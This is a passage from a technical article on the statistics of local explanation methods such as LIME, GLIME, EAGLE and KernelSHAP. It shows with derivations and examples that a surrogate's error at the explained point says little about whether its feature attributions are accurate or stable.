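The first bracket is the misfit, which is the same in every run, and the second is the sampling noise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of d + 1 numbers is at most √(d + 1) times the length of the vector they form. The noise in the point error is therefore at most √(d + 1) times the coefficient error. With ten features and a coefficient error of 0.1, the noise is at most 0.33. Lowering that bound to 0.1 would take 11 times as many samples.

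The two eight-sample runs of the AND model from earlier illustrate this split. The misfit is −1/4 in both. The first run has a point error of −3/7, so its noise is about −0.18, and its coefficient error has length 0.23. The second has a point error of −1/7, so its noise is about +0.11, and its coefficient error has length 0.27. The first run's point error is three times the second's, but the slopes in both runs miss their limit of 1/2 by exactly 1/7.

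At larger sample sizes, the noise in this model's point error has a standard deviation of about 0.43/√n. In 19 runs out of 20, the point error is within 0.03 of −0.25 with 1,000 samples and within 0.003 with 100,000.

The point error can be much larger in magnitude than 1/4. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a shape detector, a model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape is spread over p superpixels that go dark when LIME removes them, and the bandwidth is large, each of these superpixels gets a limit coefficient of 1/2^(p−1). In five runs on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 samples each, LIME's coefficients agreed with the theory. If we also calculate the intercept, we get a surrogate prediction of (p + 1)/2^p for an image that contains the shape. The point error is then 0 for one superpixel, −1/4 for two (as in the AND example), −1/2 for three and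 about −0.69 for four. Rerunning LIME on the four-superpixel image will give an error of roughly −0.69 every time.

For a linear model, image LIME has zero misfit, unlike tabular LIME, because it uses no bins. The model's output on LIME's samples is linear in the ones and zeros, so least squares leaves no residuals and recovers the limit coefficients exactly from any d + 1 linearly independent samples.

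These bounds, including the 2020 corollary, thus guarantee that the measured point error is repeatable, but they do not show how far the limit coefficients are from the gradient or from the change caused by removing a feature.

### A steady point error can hide unsteady coefficients

The point error depends only on the sum of the coefficients and the intercept, so coefficient errors that cancel in the sum leave it unchanged. A point error that barely changes between runs therefore doesn't show that the attributions barely change either.

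This can happen in an ordinary run. Suppose LIME draws eleven equally weighted samples of the AND model: (1,1) twice, (1,0) once, and (0,1) and (0,0) four times each. The fit has an intercept of −1/8 and slopes of 5/8 and 1/4, so it predicts 3/4 at (1,1), where the model outputs 1. The point error is therefore −1/4, exactly its large-sample limit. If another run swaps the counts of (1,0) and (0,1), the slopes swap too. Sampling noise then has no effect on the point error in either run, but it reverses the ranking of the two features between them.

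With ten features, β̂ has eleven entries, and the point error fixes only one combination of them, so the coefficients can still vary in the ten remaining directions. A steady point error is therefore only weak evidence that the coefficients are stable. A point error that varies widely between runs does prove that they are unstable, because if the point errors of two runs differ by some amount, their coefficient vectors differ by at least that amount divided by √(d + 1).

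### How many samples the theorems require

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) proves one bound for LIME with its ridge penalty and another for GLIME-Binomial, the paper's own sampling method. The table lists these bounds alongside the theorems for images and text. The last column uses ten features, a bandwidth of 1, ε = 0.1, η = 0.05 and a model with outputs between 0 and 1, and leaves out the numerical constants.

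| Theorem | Sufficient number of samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image LIME (Garreau and Mardaoui) | d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε² | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Text LIME (Mardaoui and Garreau) | d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε² | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| LIME with ridge penalty (Tan and colleagues) | d⁹ · 2^(8d) · e^(8/ν²) · log(4d/η) / ε² | 2 × 10³⁹ |
| GLIME-Binomial (Tan and colleagues) | d⁵ · e^(4/ν²) · log(4d/η) / ε² | 4 × 10⁹ |

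By default, LIME draws 1,000 samples for an image and 5,000 for a text. The image theorem's 4 × 10¹¹ samples are 400 million times the default for images. Including the theorem's constant of 2²¹ raises this to about 8 × 10¹⁷, which would take almost 27,000 years at a million model queries a second. Using LIME's default bandwidth of 0.25 instead of 1 raises the original 4 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10³⁷, even without constants.

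For 1,000 samples, the formula guarantees a coefficient error of at most about 2,000, even with a bandwidth of 1 and the constants left out. The model's output stays between 0 and 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing of practical value at the sample sizes people use.

This does not mean that LIME needs 4 × 10¹¹ samples. An image with ten superpixels has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of present and absent superpixels. Anyone could run the model on all of them, weight each by the kernel and compute the limit coefficients with no sampling noise whatsoever. (With 50 or 100 superpixels, this is out of the question.)

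The bound is loose partly because the proof replaces every sample's weight with the smallest possible weight, that of an image with every superpixel absent. At the default bandwidth, this weight is about 0.0003. A typical sample, with half of its superpixels absent, has a weight of about 0.5.

The theorems are more useful for proving that the coefficients approach a limit at a rate of 1/√n, and that a small bandwidth ν and a large number of features d can slow this down. Garreau and Mardaoui call the dependence on d and ν the main limitation of their result. They found that the bound on the inverse matrix is essentially tight in d, so they think the same proof is unlikely to give a better rate. They also warn that the smaller exponents for images don't justify sampling less than for text, since the difference seems to be an artifact of the proof.

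For text, Mardaoui and Garreau conjecture that the theorem's dependence on d is not tight, because their experimental results were much better than it guarantees. They ran LIME 100 times on each of several Yelp reviews. With the default 5,000 samples, the coefficients clustered around the predicted limits, and the spread was not much wider for longer reviews. With 50 samples, the coefficients varied greatly between runs.

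### What GLIME's bound adds

Tan and colleagues attribute the run-to-run changes in LIME's explanations of images to the sample weights. In their description, a sample with k absent superpixels has weight exp(−k/ν²). At a bandwidth of 0.25 and with 20 superpixels, a typical sample has ten absent and a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about one sample in 50,000 has fewer than two absent. With so little weight on the samples, the ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients toward zero, as it did for tabular LIME at a small bandwidth. The scarcity of nearly intact samples also explains the factor 2^(8d), since uniform sampling produces the intact image with probability 2^(−d).

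GLIME-Binomial includes the weights in the sampling distribution. Each superpixel is present with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/ν²)), independently of the others, and all samples have equal weight. As the number of samples grows, the coefficients converge to the same values as LIME's if the penalty is adjusted to match. The bound no longer contains the factor 2^(8d), and Tan and colleagues conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples.

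The exponents in these bounds are less certain than they appear in the table. The paper's appendix restates the theorem for LIME with d⁵2^(4d)e^(4/ν²), which lowers the example from 2 × 10³⁹ samples to 4 × 10²¹. The bound for GLIME-Binomial is meant to follow from a general theorem, but the parameter values given for it lead to d⁸e^(8/ν²), so the smaller exponents in the table would need a separate argument. Comparing the bounds also cannot prove that LIME needs more samples than GLIME-Binomial, because each bound gives a number of samples that is sufficient but may not be necessary.

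The experiments are better evidence. Tan and colleagues explained one image from each of 100 ImageNet classes with ten random seeds. They compared the 20 highest-ranked superpixels across seeds using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. At a bandwidth of 0.25, LIME's Jaccard index was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME-Binomial was stable with 200 to 400.

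But the explanations at this bandwidth may be stable only because the samples barely vary. By the printed formula, each superpixel is absent about once in nine million draws, so 1,024 samples of a 20-superpixel image would almost always be identical copies of the intact image. A regression on identical copies gives every superpixel the same coefficient, and rerunning it doesn't change the result. With the usual penalty of 1, the point error is practically zero, but the explanation doesn't show which superpixels matter. If the experiments used the formula as printed, this could be why GLIME-Binomial's Jaccard index with 1,024 samples is 0.998 at a bandwidth of 0.25 but only 0.661 at 5.

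The explanation of LIME's instability also depends on the kernel. Garreau and Mardaoui say the default code uses the cosine distance, which, at a bandwidth of 0.25, gives an image with half of it removed a weight of 0.5 rather than 10⁻⁷⁰. They think the penalty is small enough to ignore with weights of that size and 1,000 samples.

### Measuring the noise

Because the worst-case bounds are loose, a user who wants an interval has to estimate the noise from the samples. The simplest way is to repeat the run. If a coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.02 over 20 runs, a single run is typically within 0.04 of the average. The average point error over the same runs estimates the misfit, and its spread estimates the noise. When queries to the model are slow or expensive, the user can instead bootstrap, which means redrawing at random with replacement from the stored samples and refitting the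 surrogate each time.

S-LIME, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2021, uses a statistical test to decide how many samples to draw. (It is a different method from the s-LIME of Gaudel and colleagues.) The test relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of n independent draws is approximately normal for large n, with a standard deviation that shrinks as 1/√n.

Suppose such a test is used to choose between two words for the explanation. Their estimated scores differ by 0.02, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 from sample to sample. After 1,000 samples, the standard error is 0.016, so the gap could easily be due to chance. After about 2,400 samples, a gap of this size would pass the usual 5% test. The test needs thousands of samples rather than billions because it uses the observed variation instead of the worst possible variation. If the two words matter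 equally, however, no number of samples will separate them reliably. Tan and colleagues note that S-LIME is more stable but takes substantially more computation time.

A test of this kind makes feature selection reproducible. It does not measure or reduce the surrogate's misfit, since the order of two features can be perfectly stable even when the surrogate fits the model badly.

### Bayesian surrogates

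Slack and colleagues proposed BayesLIME in 2021, along with BayesSHAP, a version for KernelSHAP, which is a surrogate method that estimates Shapley values. Both attach an interval to each attribution after a single run. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, set out the statistical model behind them. It treats the output for sample z as

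f(z) = zᵀφ + e,

where φ holds the coefficients and e is normally distributed noise with variance τ²/π(z), so that distant samples are noisier. Before seeing any data, the method assumes that the coefficients are normally distributed around zero. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution for φ whose mean is the ridge solution with λ = 1. Its covariance is τ²(ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹, where Z contains the samples as rows, W is a diagonal matrix of their weights and I is the identity matrix.

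This separates uncertainty about the coefficients from the surrogate's prediction error. The matrix ZᵀWZ grows with the number of samples, so the intervals for the coefficients shrink. The estimate of τ² measures how far the model's outputs are from the surrogate's predictions, so it shrinks toward zero only if the surrogate fits perfectly. For the AND model with equal weights and an intercept, 1,000 samples give each slope a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.53, and τ is about 0.25. With 100,000 samples, the interval narrows to about 0.497 to 0.503, but τ is still about 0.25.

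A user who sees only the interval might think that each feature's effect is almost certainly close to 1/2, although at the explained point it is 1. The interval is correct for the limit coefficient. The value of τ indicates that the surrogate's form is wrong, but it describes the typical error across the neighbourhood, not the error at the explained point. Treating the errors as random is also a simplification, because the AND model always gives the same output for (1,1) and the surrogate always underestimates it.

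### Choosing the samples

A Bayesian surrogate can also guide the choice of samples. BayesLIME prefers samples for which its prediction is most uncertain. Chugh and colleagues argue that this overlooks how close a sample is to the explained point, and propose EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations). In their experiments, EAGLE starts with ten random samples. It then generates 1,000 candidates at a time and passes to the model the ten with the highest values of

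π(z) · zᵀVz, where V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹.

zᵀVz is large if the candidate would test a combination of features that earlier samples left uncertain. The weight π(z) favours candidates near the explained point. Chugh and colleagues prove that, for one sample at a time, this rule maximises the expected reduction in uncertainty about the coefficients.

They also derive a sample size. If some true vector φ* generates the outputs through a linear model with normal noise, then the estimate is within ε of φ* with probability at least 1 − η after a number of samples of order

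(d + log(1/η)) / (κε²).

The number κ measures how evenly the samples cover all directions. The required number of samples grows at least as fast as d², although Chugh and colleagues describe it as linear in d, because κ also depends on d. They assume that every sample vector has length at most 1, which limits κ to at most 1/d. For ten features, ε = 0.1, η = 0.05, a noise standard deviation of 0.25, a φ* of length 1 and the largest possible κ, the full formula gives about 5,300 samples.

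That is far below the image theorem's 4 × 10¹¹, but the two theorems use different feature scalings and assumptions. The image theorem holds for any bounded model, whereas the EAGLE theorem assumes that the model is linear apart from random noise. This assumption rules out misfit, which a real model usually has.

Misfit matters more for EAGLE than for LIME, because the choice of samples affects the limit coefficients. In the AND example, changing the relative weights of the four combinations moved both slopes from 1/2 to 2/3. Sampling some combinations more often has the same effect as giving them more weight, so EAGLE's coefficients may converge to different values from LIME's, even with the same kernel. EAGLE's rule for choosing samples does not use the model's outputs, so with the same candidates it chooses the same samples for a linear model as for a highly irregular one.

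Chugh and colleagues tested reproducibility on 50 inputs from each of six data sets, with 500 queries per explanation. The model was a random forest for the four tabular sets and a neural network for the two image sets. The table gives the average Jaccard index of the top five features across repeated runs.

| Method | COMPAS | German Credit | Adult | Magic | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
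| LIME | 0.772 | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| GLIME | 0.635 | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.624 | 0.519 | 0.920 |
| BayesLIME | 0.770 | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.617 | 0.765 | 0.755 |
| EAGLE | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.861 | 0.825 |

EAGLE improved on LIME on every data set, though on COMPAS, a data set on reoffending, the gain of 0.03 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.12 between inputs. BayesLIME was about as stable as LIME on the tabular data, so reporting the uncertainty did little to reduce it. GLIME beat LIME only on ImageNet, the data set GLIME's inventors had used.

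EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce the uncertainty about the coefficients as much as BayesLIME did with 500. On COMPAS, EAGLE took 8.2 seconds per explanation and BayesLIME took 14.6, but LIME took only 0.11 seconds for the same number of queries. In the time EAGLE takes for one explanation, a user could run LIME about 72 times and average the results, which would cut the sampling noise more than eightfold. Choosing samples carefully makes more sense when each query is slow or costs money.

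## Can the error be small when the attributions are wrong, or large when they are right?

More samples reduce the sampling noise but do not remove the misfit. To see what the misfit at the explained point shows about the attributions, we first consider surrogates with unlimited samples, which have no sampling noise. The results below are derivations from the least-squares equations, not published findings about LIME, though most closely resemble results in the statistics of experiments and of Boolean functions.

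As we saw, the point error fixes only one combination of the surrogate's d slopes and its intercept. For any slopes w whatsoever, the surrogate

g(x) = f(ξ) + w·(x − ξ)

has a point error of zero, because the last term vanishes at x = ξ. If a model values a house of 100 square metres at €300,000, a surrogate that adds €2,000 per extra square metre can match this value exactly, and so can one that subtracts €2,000. (Some methods force the surrogate through this point by design.) Conversely, adding a constant to a surrogate with perfect slopes gives it any point error we like.

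This argument alone does not rule out prediction error as a hint about how reliable the attributions are, because LIME does not choose its slopes arbitrarily. It fits the slopes and the intercept to the same samples by least squares, so a model that is hard to fit might make both inaccurate.

### Samples on both sides of the explained point

Suppose that the surrogate uses numerical features directly, without bins, and that the samples are symmetric around the explained point. For every sample at ξ + u, there is another at ξ − u with the same weight. We can then split the model into two parts:

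f_even(u) = [f(ξ + u) + f(ξ − u)] / 2

f_odd(u) = [f(ξ + u) − f(ξ − u)] / 2

The even part has the same value at equal distances on either side of ξ, like a parabola. The odd part changes sign, like a straight line through the origin, and is zero at ξ, so f(ξ) = f_even(0).

Write the surrogate as g(ξ + u) = b + w·u, which makes b its prediction at the explained point. Setting the derivatives of the weighted squared error to zero gives the normal equations, where E is the weighted average over the samples:

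b + w·E[u] = E[f]

b·E[u] + E[uuᵀ]w = E[u·f]

By symmetry, E[u] is zero, so b is simply the average output. The odd part cancels out of that average. In E[u·f], on the other hand, the even part cancels, because u times an even function changes sign from one side to the other. This leaves

w = E[uuᵀ]⁻¹ E[u·f_odd]

g(ξ) − f(ξ) = E[f_even] − f_even(0).

The slopes depend only on the odd part of the model, and the point error depends only on the even part. Replacing the even part with any other even function can therefore change the point error but not the slopes.

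Designers of experiments rely on the same separation in a foldover design, where they run a list of test settings and also run it with all the signs reversed. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (Stallrich, Singh and colleagues, 2025) explains that this keeps squared terms and two-factor interactions, which are all even, from biasing the estimated linear effects. The paper's regression equations still link those terms to the intercept, so the intercept absorbs any that the experimenter leaves out.

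### Two models with opposite results

Suppose the explained point is ξ = 0 and the samples come from a standard normal distribution. Then x², x⁴ and x⁶ average to 1, 3 and 15, and odd powers of x average to zero.

The model f = x + 5x² has a gradient of 1 at zero. Its surrogate has a slope of E[x² + 5x³] = 1, which matches the gradient exactly. But the surrogate predicts E[x + 5x²] = 5 at zero, where the model's output is 0.

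The model f = −x + x³ has a gradient of −1 at zero. Its surrogate has a slope of E[−x² + x⁴] = 2, which has the wrong sign and twice the magnitude. The point error at zero is still zero because the model is odd.

| Model | Gradient at 0 | Surrogate's slope | Point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 5x² | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| −x + x³ | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Narrowing the neighbourhood does not make the point error more informative. If the samples have standard deviation τ, the surrogate for x + 5x² has a slope of 1 and a point error of 5τ². Reducing τ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the error from 5 to 0.05, but the slope was already correct and does not change. For −x + x³, the slope is 3τ² − 1, so the same reduction moves it from 2 to −0.97, close to the true gradient of −1, while the point error stays at zero.

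For a smooth model and a small τ, a Taylor expansion shows that the point error is roughly τ²/2 times the sum of the model's second derivatives, one for each feature. A slope differs from the corresponding gradient component by roughly τ²/2 times a sum of third derivatives. The model's second derivatives at a point do not restrict its third derivatives there. *A Class of Multilevel Nonregular Designs for Studying Quantitative Factors* (2018) describes the counterpart in designed experiments. Its designs keep second-order terms separate from the linear estimates, but third-order terms that the regression omits still bias those estimates.

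The point error can also miss curvature, because the second derivatives may cancel. A test used in industrial experiments has the same limitation. Experimenters run a process at combinations of low and high settings, add some runs at the centre, and compare the two averages. *Response surface designs*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, explains that this comparison can detect quadratic effects but mixes them all together. The difference between the averages is the point error of a linear surrogate fitted to the outer runs, with the centre as the explained point. *Chapter 6. Supplemental Text Material*, a supplement to a textbook on experimental design, shows that for a quadratic model the expected value of this difference is the sum of the coefficients of the squared terms. These terms add up at a peak, which curves downwards in every direction, but they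 cancel at a saddle such as x₁² − x₂², so the difference there is zero.

### The noise that curvature adds

Random samples are symmetric only on average, so in any one run the even part of the function shifts the fitted slopes somewhat. With 5,000 random samples, the slope for x + 5x² has a standard deviation of about 0.22 around its limit of 1. If the function were a straight line, the slope would have no such noise. To this extent, a large point error can accompany less reproducible attributions.

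The odd part can also make the slope noisy, and the point error does not show this. For −x + x³, the slope has a standard deviation of about 0.09 over such runs, while the point error usually stays within 0.07 of zero.

Drawing the samples in mirrored pairs keeps the even part from affecting the attributions. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, prove a version of this for features that are present or absent. In that setting, the mirror image of a photograph without its sky is the sky alone, and both must have the same weight. Paired sampling then splits the regression into separate fits of the odd and even parts, and Shapley values depend only on the odd part. In their comparison with 10,000 samples, unpaired sampling was less accurate on every data set. They warn that pairing isn't always better, because it halves the number of independent observations.

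Their pairs are symmetric around the midpoint between the full and the empty image. The explained point is the full image, which is at the edge of the sample space, so the separation between slopes and point error does not apply there. Present/absent features need their own calculation, given below.

### Wrong by which standard?

One could object that the slope of 2 for −x + x³ isn't wrong at all. The model's output does rise with x over most of the range, and a linear regression is supposed to summarise the trend. With normally distributed samples, a result known as Stein's lemma makes this precise:

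w = E[∇f(x)].

The regression slopes equal the average gradient over the neighbourhood. The gradient of −x + x³ is 3x² − 1, which averages to 2. *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation* (2023) uses the lemma to argue that such a regression estimates the average gradient, not the gradient at a point. The equality depends on the inputs being normally distributed, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) notes a systematic bias when they deviate substantially from that distribution. For instance, −x + x³ is zero at both −1 and 1, so a regression on samples at only those two points has a slope of 0, though the gradient at both is 2.

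The objection is fair, but the point error still does not show which attributions are accurate. If the target is the average gradient, both surrogates in the table are exactly right, even though their point errors are 5 and 0. If the target is the gradient at the explained point, the surrogate with the larger point error is the accurate one.

An average trend also changes with the neighbourhood. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) used LIME to explain a random forest trained on the German Credit data. Halving the bandwidth changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. They accept that variable importance has several definitions and no single ground truth, but they require at minimum that a local attribution give no importance to features that neither affect the output nor depend on features that do.

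They test LIME on a model that outputs 2x₂ if x₆ is at most zero and 5x₄ otherwise. We can calculate the slopes of a linear surrogate without bins at a point where x₆ is −0.5 and the other features are zero, using independent standard normal samples around it. About 31% of the samples land on the other side of the switch, so x₄ gets a slope of 0.31 × 5, or about 1.5, and x₂ gets 0.69 × 2, or about 1.4. The point error is zero, but the surrogate ranks x₄ first, even though the model ignores x₄ everywhere on the explained point's side of the switch.

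In the predictive sense, the point error does carry some information. The residuals of a least-squares fit with an intercept have a weighted average of zero, and it follows that

E[(g(x) − g(ξ)) − (f(x) − f(ξ))] = −(g(ξ) − f(ξ)).

The left-hand side is the average amount by which the surrogate overpredicts the change in output from the explained point to a sample. The identity holds whether or not the samples are symmetric. For x + 5x², moving from 0 to 1 raises the output by 6, but the slope predicts a rise of 1. Moving from 0 to −1 raises the output by 4, but the slope predicts a fall of 1. Both predictions are too low by 5, and the point error of +5 correctly indicates this bias.

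A point error of zero means only that the surrogate's overpredictions and underpredictions balance. For −x + x³, moving from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output by 0.375, but the surrogate, with a slope of 2, predicts a rise of 1. Moving from 0 to −0.5 raises the output by 0.375, but the surrogate predicts a fall of 1. It gets the direction of the change wrong for every move of less than 1, which covers about 68% of the samples.

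### When the explained point is off-centre

By default, LIME samples tabular data around the mean of the training data. The kernel gives more weight to samples near the explained point, but the weighted samples still aren't centred on it. The model's curvature then affects both the surrogate's slope and its error at that point, which might seem to restore a link between the two.

Suppose the function is again x + 5x² and the explained point is still 0, but the samples are centred at m, with a standard deviation of 1. The surrogate's slope is the average gradient, 1 + 10m, and the point error is 5(1 − m²).

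| Centre of samples m | Slope (gradient is 1) | Point error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 16 | −6.25 |

As the centre m moves from 0 to 1, the surrogate's slope gets steadily less accurate while its error at the explained point shrinks. At m = 1, that error is zero, but the slope is eleven times too steep. For any quadratic model of one feature, the surrogate likewise has zero error at the explained point and the wrong slope when that point is one standard deviation from the centre of the weighted samples.

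This distance is not unusual. In the earlier example with ξ = 1.5 and a bandwidth of 1, the weighted samples had a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.5, so the explained point was 1.06 standard deviations from the mean. A surrogate for f = 5x² without bins would have a slope of 7.5 there, half the true gradient of 15. It would predict 10.9 where the model outputs 11.25, and a user would probably be satisfied with that 3% error.

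### Present and absent features

For texts and images, write each feature as sⱼ = 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. Any model of such features is a sum of products:

f(s) = c₀ + Σ cⱼsⱼ + Σ cⱼₖsⱼsₖ + (products of three or more features).

If all combinations have equal weight, these products are orthogonal: the product of any two different terms averages to zero. Least squares can then estimate each coefficient separately, so the best linear surrogate keeps c₀ and the coefficients cⱼ unchanged and drops all other terms. *Chapter 6. Supplemental Text Material* works out the separate estimation for two features. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, present the surrogate result and a weighted version in which each feature has its own probability of being present. They credit the unweighted linear case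 to Hammer and Holzman. The result comes from game theory, where the slopes are called the Banzhaf power index, a measure of a voter's influence.

At the explained point every sⱼ is 1, so every product is 1 too. The model's output is the sum of all its coefficients, and the surrogate's prediction is the same sum without the interactions. The point error is therefore

g(ξ) − f(ξ) = −(sum of all interaction coefficients),

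and its size is the absolute value of that sum. The logical AND is 1/4 + s₁/4 + s₂/4 + s₁s₂/4, which gives the familiar point error of −1/4. (Going from absent to present changes sⱼ by 2, so the coefficient of 1/4 corresponds to the earlier slope of 1/2.) A logical OR has the same slopes but an interaction of −1/4, so its point error is +1/4.

Interactions of opposite sign can cancel. The model f = s₁(s₂ − s₃) consists of two interactions with coefficients 1 and −1. Its surrogate is zero everywhere, and the model's output at (1,1,1) is also zero, so the point error is zero. The surrogate's three slopes are zero too, yet removing the second feature lowers the model's output by 2, and removing the third raises it by 2. R² is 0, so at least in this case a user who checks it would notice that something is wrong.

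In a less contrived model, a surrogate with misleading attributions can match the score exactly and also have a respectable R². Suppose a spam filter adds one point if a message contains both "free" and "prize", and another point if it contains "click" or "link". A message with all four words scores 2. The surrogate's errors on the two rules cancel for this message, so it also predicts 2, with a slope of 1/2 for every word and an R² of 2/3. But deleting "free" lowers the filter's score by 1, while deleting "click" doesn't change it.

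If features interact only in pairs, the point error is proportional to the sum of the surrogate's errors on single-feature removals. Removing feature j lowers the model's output by 2(cⱼ + Σₖ cⱼₖ), while the surrogate predicts a drop of 2cⱼ. Summing the differences over all features counts each pair twice, so the total is four times the sum of the interactions, or −4 times the point error. For the AND, the surrogate underpredicts the drop from each of the two removals by 1/2, and the point error is −1/4. A non-zero point error in such a fit therefore proves that the surrogate mispredicts at least one single removal, but it doesn't identify the feature. If the point error is zero, the surrogate may still mispredict several removals by amounts that cancel out.

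### Large errors from penalties and dropped features

The surrogates discussed so far were all fitted by plain least squares on all features. The software's usual settings can also produce a large point error, even when the model is exactly linear in the surrogate's features.

When features are coded as 0 and 1 and n equally weighted samples are spread evenly over all combinations of them, a ridge penalty of λ multiplies every slope by n/(n + 4λ). The slopes' ranking and ratios stay the same. For f = 3z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ with all three features present, 1,000 samples and λ = 1,000, the slopes shrink from 3, 2 and 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The surrogate predicts 3.6 instead of 6, a point error of −2.4. A user who only wants to know which feature matters most still gets the right answer.

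At the default λ = 1, the slopes shrink this much only if the samples have little total weight, as in the earlier examples with small bandwidths. Ridge can also change the ranking of features when their variances differ, because it shrinks the slopes of low-variance features more.

Dropping features has a similar effect. Suppose a linear model scores a 50-word review, with a slope of 0.1 for five of the words and 0.01 for the other 45. Its output is 0.95. If the surrogate keeps only the five strongest words and weights all word combinations equally, their slopes remain exactly 0.1. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, state the general result that the Banzhaf index still gives the coefficients when the approximation may use only specified variables. The intercept absorbs the dropped words' average contribution, 0.225, but at the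 explained point they contribute 0.45. The surrogate therefore predicts 0.725, a point error of −0.225, which is nearly a quarter of the output. R² is still about 0.92, because many small effects add little to the variance.

In LIME's own text samples, the number of words kept is random, so a sample that contains one word is more likely to contain another. If we ignore the kernel, any two words have a correlation of about 1/3. The slopes of the five remaining words then include part of the effect of the 45 dropped ones, and rise from 0.1 to about 0.16. The point error shrinks to about −0.06 because the reported slopes are about 64% too large. The ranking is unaffected only because every pair of words in this example has the same correlation.

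### What a non-zero error rules out

We saw with image LIME that if a model is linear in its features, unpenalised least squares on all of them reproduces it exactly, given enough different samples. A non-zero point error from such a fit therefore means the model is not exactly linear in those features.

The conclusion applies only to the features the surrogate uses. The model f = 10x is linear in x but not in the bins of tabular LIME, so the surrogate's non-zero point errors are not evidence of curvature in x. The last two examples show that the inference is invalid if the surrogate is fitted with a penalty or a shortened feature list. If the surrogate's features do not fully determine the model's output, as with bins, the user also has to allow for sampling noise, for example by comparing the average point error over repeated runs with its standard error.

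The curvature test for industrial experiments works the same way. It divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error and rejects the hypothesis that the quadratic coefficients add up to zero if the result is too large. A small result does not show that each coefficient is zero, because they can cancel. NIST nevertheless says that a model without quadratic terms may be appropriate when there is no such difference. Engineers may know their process well enough to expect that its curvatures won't cancel, but someone explaining a black-box model usually has no comparable knowledge.

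We also learn little from refuting exact linearity, since hardly anyone expects a neural network or a random forest to be exactly linear. Even a tiny departure from linearity can produce a nonzero error. For example, x + 0.01x² has a point error of 0.01 under standard normal samples, though its surrogate is excellent by almost any standard. Nor does a small error confirm that the attributions are right, because −x + x³, the spam filter and the vanishing features of tabular LIME all have misleading attributions despite a small or zero point error.

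## What does a zero error mean when the method forces it?

Some methods require their attributions to add up to the model's output, so their point error is always zero. That zero doesn't show whether an explanation is good or bad, because any set of slopes can meet the requirement if the intercept makes up the difference. But the requirement also changes how the surrogate fits the model, which can make the attributions better or worse.

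### KernelSHAP and local accuracy

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, the best-known of these methods. Like LIME, KernelSHAP treats features as present or absent and fits a linear surrogate by weighted least squares. It makes a feature absent by replacing its value with values from a background data set and averaging the model's outputs.

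Lundberg and Lee wanted attributions with three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the intercept and the attributions add up to f(ξ), so the point error is zero. *Missingness* means that a feature missing from the explained input gets an attribution of zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. They proved that only the Shapley values have all three properties. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

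KernelSHAP obtains these values by giving a sample with m of the d features present the weight

π = (d − 1) / (C(d, m) · m · (d − m)),

where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m features out of d. With ten features, a sample with one feature present or one absent has a weight of 0.1, which is 70 times the weight of a sample with five present. The formula divides by zero when all features are present or all are absent. Lundberg and Lee turn these infinite weights into two constraints: the surrogate must match the model exactly on both samples. The constraints remove two unknowns from the regression, so one attribution is simply whatever remains of the output after the intercept and the others.

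For the logical AND, KernelSHAP gives the same two attributions of 1/2 as LIME with equal weights. It changes only the intercept, from −1/4 to 0, which removes the point error.

With more than two features, the attributions can differ too. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that different weights give such a regression different recognisable coefficients, and that one particular choice yields the Shapley values. For an AND of three features, KernelSHAP gives attributions of 1/3 and a point error of zero, whereas the slopes for LIME's shape detector earlier were 1/4 and the point error was −1/2. Removing any one feature lowers the output by 1, so both methods greatly understate that change. KernelSHAP's constraints guarantee a correct prediction only when all features are removed at once.

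The constraints also hide sampling noise, because they keep the sum exact even when the individual attributions are noisy. With many features, KernelSHAP can run the model on only a random selection of feature combinations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that the resulting estimates have bias and variance.

Suppose a model takes three features, computes the AND of the first two and ignores the third, so the Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. A very short run might contain only two samples apart from the constrained ones, one with the first feature alone and one with the first and third together. The model outputs 0 for both, and the regression returns attributions of 0, 1 and 0. Another run might instead sample the second feature alone and the second and third together, and return 1, 0 and 0. The two runs rank the first two features in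 opposite orders, but the point error is zero in both.

### What an additivity check can catch

If the attributions of such a method do not add up, something has gone wrong in the computation. SHAP, the Python library for these methods, has an option for tree models called check_additivity. According to its documentation, the option tests whether the SHAP values sum to the model's output and "will catch potential unforeseen errors". The documentation for Seldon's Alibi toolkit, which wraps SHAP's tree explainer, adds that the check applies when the user explains the model's raw output, and that it compares the sum of the SHAP values with that output minus its expected value.

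Checking the sum of the attributions is a useful test of software that computes them without imposing that sum. It would be almost pointless for KernelSHAP, which sets one attribution to whatever remains of the required total after the others are subtracted, so the sum is correct even when the others are wrong.

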